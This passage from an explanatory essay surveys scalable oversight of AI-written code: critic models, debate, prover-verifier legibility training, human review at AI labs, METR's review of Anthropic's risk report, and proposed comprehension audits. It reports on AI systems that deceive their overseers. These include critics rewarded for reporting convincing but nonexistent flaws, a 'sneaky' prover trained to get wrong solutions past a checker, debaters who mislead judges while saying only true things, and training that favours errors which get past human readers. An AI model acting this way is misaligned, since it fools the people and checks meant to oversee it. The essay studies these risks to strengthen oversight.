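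A good criticism improves the verdict and teaches the reader about one flaw, but it doesn't help him understand the rest of the change. When the critic finds nothing, the reader learns very little. He may also look mainly where the critic points, as the developers Tufano and colleagues studied seem to have done. Training the critic can go wrong in the same way as training the model it reviews, because a critic rewarded for persuasive criticism may learn to report convincing flaws that aren't there. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have mostly not tested critics on errors subtle enough to mislead people.

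### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a person or weaker model judges between them. Each debater wins by exposing weaknesses in the other's case, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018 in *AI safety via debate*, arguing that defending a lie should be harder than refuting one.

Their first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only six pixels of each picture. Two debaters saw the whole picture, claimed it showed different digits, and took turns revealing pixels that supported their claims. The judge was right 88.9% of the time after a debate, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels.

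In a debate about software, one model could claim that the web shop's change is safe and the other that it is not. The second model then narrows its claim to the settings code, then to the fallback, then to one address. The judge only has to check whether that address belongs to the old database. If each exchange halves the disputed part, ten exchanges reduce a change of about 1,000 lines to a single line. This works well when the fault is in one place, but less well when every line is fine and the change leaves something out.

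Later experiments used questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the debaters with language models, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without help.

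Judges in these experiments lacked information that the debaters could quote to them, whereas a code reviewer can see all the code but lacks the time or skill to analyse it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges and found that debate clearly helped, compared with answering unaided, when the debaters had extra information. Results were mixed when the judge could see everything. The evidence for debate is therefore weakest in the situation most like code review.

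*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that debaters can steer how a judge interprets the evidence while saying only true things, even when the judge reaches the right verdict. For example, the judge might correctly reject the shop's change but come away thinking that the only problem was an outdated address. The next time, he would approve a fallback to a current address, even though it would still hide the missing settings file.

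Debate saves effort because the judge doesn't have to understand all of the work, so a successful debate can leave comprehension debt as high as before. A judge who reads the whole exchange will usually learn something, but the experiments measured judges' verdicts, not what they could explain afterwards.

### Solutions that weaker checkers can follow

Another approach is to train the model to write work that is easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI had a strong model solve school maths problems and trained a much weaker model, the checker, to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The strong model alternated between a helpful role, in which it was rewarded for correct solutions that the checker accepted, and a sneaky role, in which it was rewarded for wrong solutions that the checker accepted. They then retrained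 the checker on both types of solution and repeated the process, so it learned to spot increasingly subtle errors.

People with little time also got better at judging the helpful solutions as training went on, although only the weaker model had checked solutions during training. When the researchers instead trained the strong model only to get the right answer, people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging its solutions as they had before that training. However, the model trained to write solutions that were easier to judge solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers.

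Legibility training has the best chance of restoring understanding, because it changes what people read rather than telling them what to conclude. But Kirchner and colleagues measured whether people could judge a solution, not whether they could explain it. People also got worse at judging the sneaky solutions. Training for a convincing style therefore helps only if it also reliably rewards correct work. School maths has an answer key for this, but a new web shop feature doesn't, and its tests may be as incomplete as those in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where training made programs harder to follow.

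Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight method in production, although Anthropic's code reviewer could count as one because it works as a critic, though it isn't called one. They also write that they know of no research on extending human understanding to the amount of code and experiments that AI now produces, and this claim is easier to defend.

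### Human review inside AI laboratories

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The Decoder reports that Claude's share of Anthropic's production code was in the low single digits before February 2025. Much of the code now comes from the kind of system it helps to build, so a mistake reviewers miss may end up in the training or testing of the next model. Bodkin and colleagues point out that such mistakes can be hard to detect and expensive to fix, because the company may have to retrain the model.

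Accounts from the middle of 2026 differ on how much of this code people read. Anthropic's engineers "review generated changes, and decide what is merged", according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review as the main constraint on the company's work. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, places Anthropic at step 3 on a scale of AI adoption and "pushing toward 4". Bodkin and colleagues summarise step 3 as automated development in which people intervene only for exceptions. These accounts could all be true if they describe different teams or months.

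Cherny's own output shows why exceptions are attractive. In January, he wrote that he had submitted 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude (Fortune, 2026). Somebody would have needed 18 hours to review the 27 at 40 minutes each, the rough figure for Google.

OpenAI writes in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. None of these tasks requires reading code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher there, wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore" and that his colleagues increasingly depend on models even to see what is going on. Another OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, wrote that people had still been reading the code one or two generations of models earlier. Bodkin and colleagues quote both. The two researchers don't speak for OpenAI, but they had no obvious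 reason to exaggerate how little code they read.

OpenAI's agents still fail often enough for this to matter. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running models. A crash makes a failure obvious, but someone has to read the code to catch a plausible wrong result.

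Public projects provide some indirect evidence. Bodkin and colleagues analysed pull requests from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use got a human review, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with AI use, but the gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. Among 42 accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of pull requests, the share that got a human review fell from about 50% to below 30%. In projects that were active throughout, it fell to about 40%.

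Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell much further. By June 2026, they were at 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests with detectable AI use and 46% for the rest. But the typical regular contributor was submitting 2.83 times as much code. If that growth held across all the code, reviewers wrote between 2% and 30% more comments in total. They may therefore be putting in as much effort as before but spreading it over nearly three times as much code, as the reviewers at He and colleagues' company seem to have done.

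### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misaligned models, whose behaviour conflicts with what their developers intend, are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. It lists pull request reviews among the measures that can block harmful actions inside the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this part of the report in October.

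In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

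METR describes the review as relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test how well the company's engineers read code. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

Weak checks are good enough if models can't do much harm, but limited capability offers less reassurance as models improve. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had already raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The argument for safety will have to depend more on safeguards such as code review, just as engineers are reading a smaller share of the code.

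In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. METR had much better access for a November assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and could check more of the company's claims. However, METR discloses in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can check fewer of METR's claims than before.

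### Whether people should keep reading

Part of the case for human reading is that the alternatives have limits. Human reviewers share fewer blind spots with AI reviewers than leading models seem to share with each other, and a proof is useful only if it proves the right statement. Somebody also has to notice when the automated checks stop working. Bodkin and colleagues argue that people need to understand the software that monitors AI systems before they can rely on it.

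*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) offers some evidence from social science. Three experts graded the results of 280 AI-assisted research projects without knowing how each had been run, and the study concludes that human oversight makes such research reliable. The researchers counted it as a success when the person in charge stopped a project because of a design flaw. That is a fair way to score a safety check, but it would also give a perfect score to someone who rejected every project.

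The main argument against increasing human review in step with output is the time it would take. Anthropic's engineers each shipped about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to The Decoder. If review time grew as much, the 2.6 hours a week that the median Google developer spends on review would become 21. In its filing, Anthropic puts the increase at over 45 times for the third quarter, perhaps because it counts code differently. At that rate, 2.6 hours would become 117.

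More time wouldn't necessarily help, either. Wen and colleagues' students tried slightly harder on the trained model's programs and did worse. Combining people with AI doesn't guarantee improvement. A meta-analysis of 106 studies, cited in *READY or Not* (2026), found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *READY or Not* also warns that mandatory human oversight can give false assurance when the people responsible can't do the checking.

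Both cases can be right about different work. Reading still catches honest mistakes and errors selected only for passing tests, as it did for the colleague in the web shop. It is a poor defence against errors that training has selected for getting past readers, and nobody can read everything. Limited human attention may therefore be most useful for examining a small sample of important work closely enough to explain it.

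Bodkin and colleagues propose to test that with "comprehension audits". Independent experts choose a piece of research or code and question the people responsible at short notice, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The team can't use AI to answer. For each important part, at least one person has to explain how it is designed, how it behaves and why the team built it that way. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since no one fully can. If the team fails, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the team understands it.

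The company can audit a sample instead of everything. If a share f of its projects would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If 5% would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. Audits could therefore reveal that a laboratory is losing control of its work, but they would be a poor way to find a single dangerous change. If one project in a thousand has a problem, 17 random audits have less than a 2% chance of including it.

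Comprehension audits measure understanding directly, so they would address the weakness that critics, debate and legible solutions do not. No laboratory has tried them yet, and the people who propose them expect the grading rules to need work. A team can also understand its work and still miss its flaws, as many participants in Di Biase and colleagues' experiment did.
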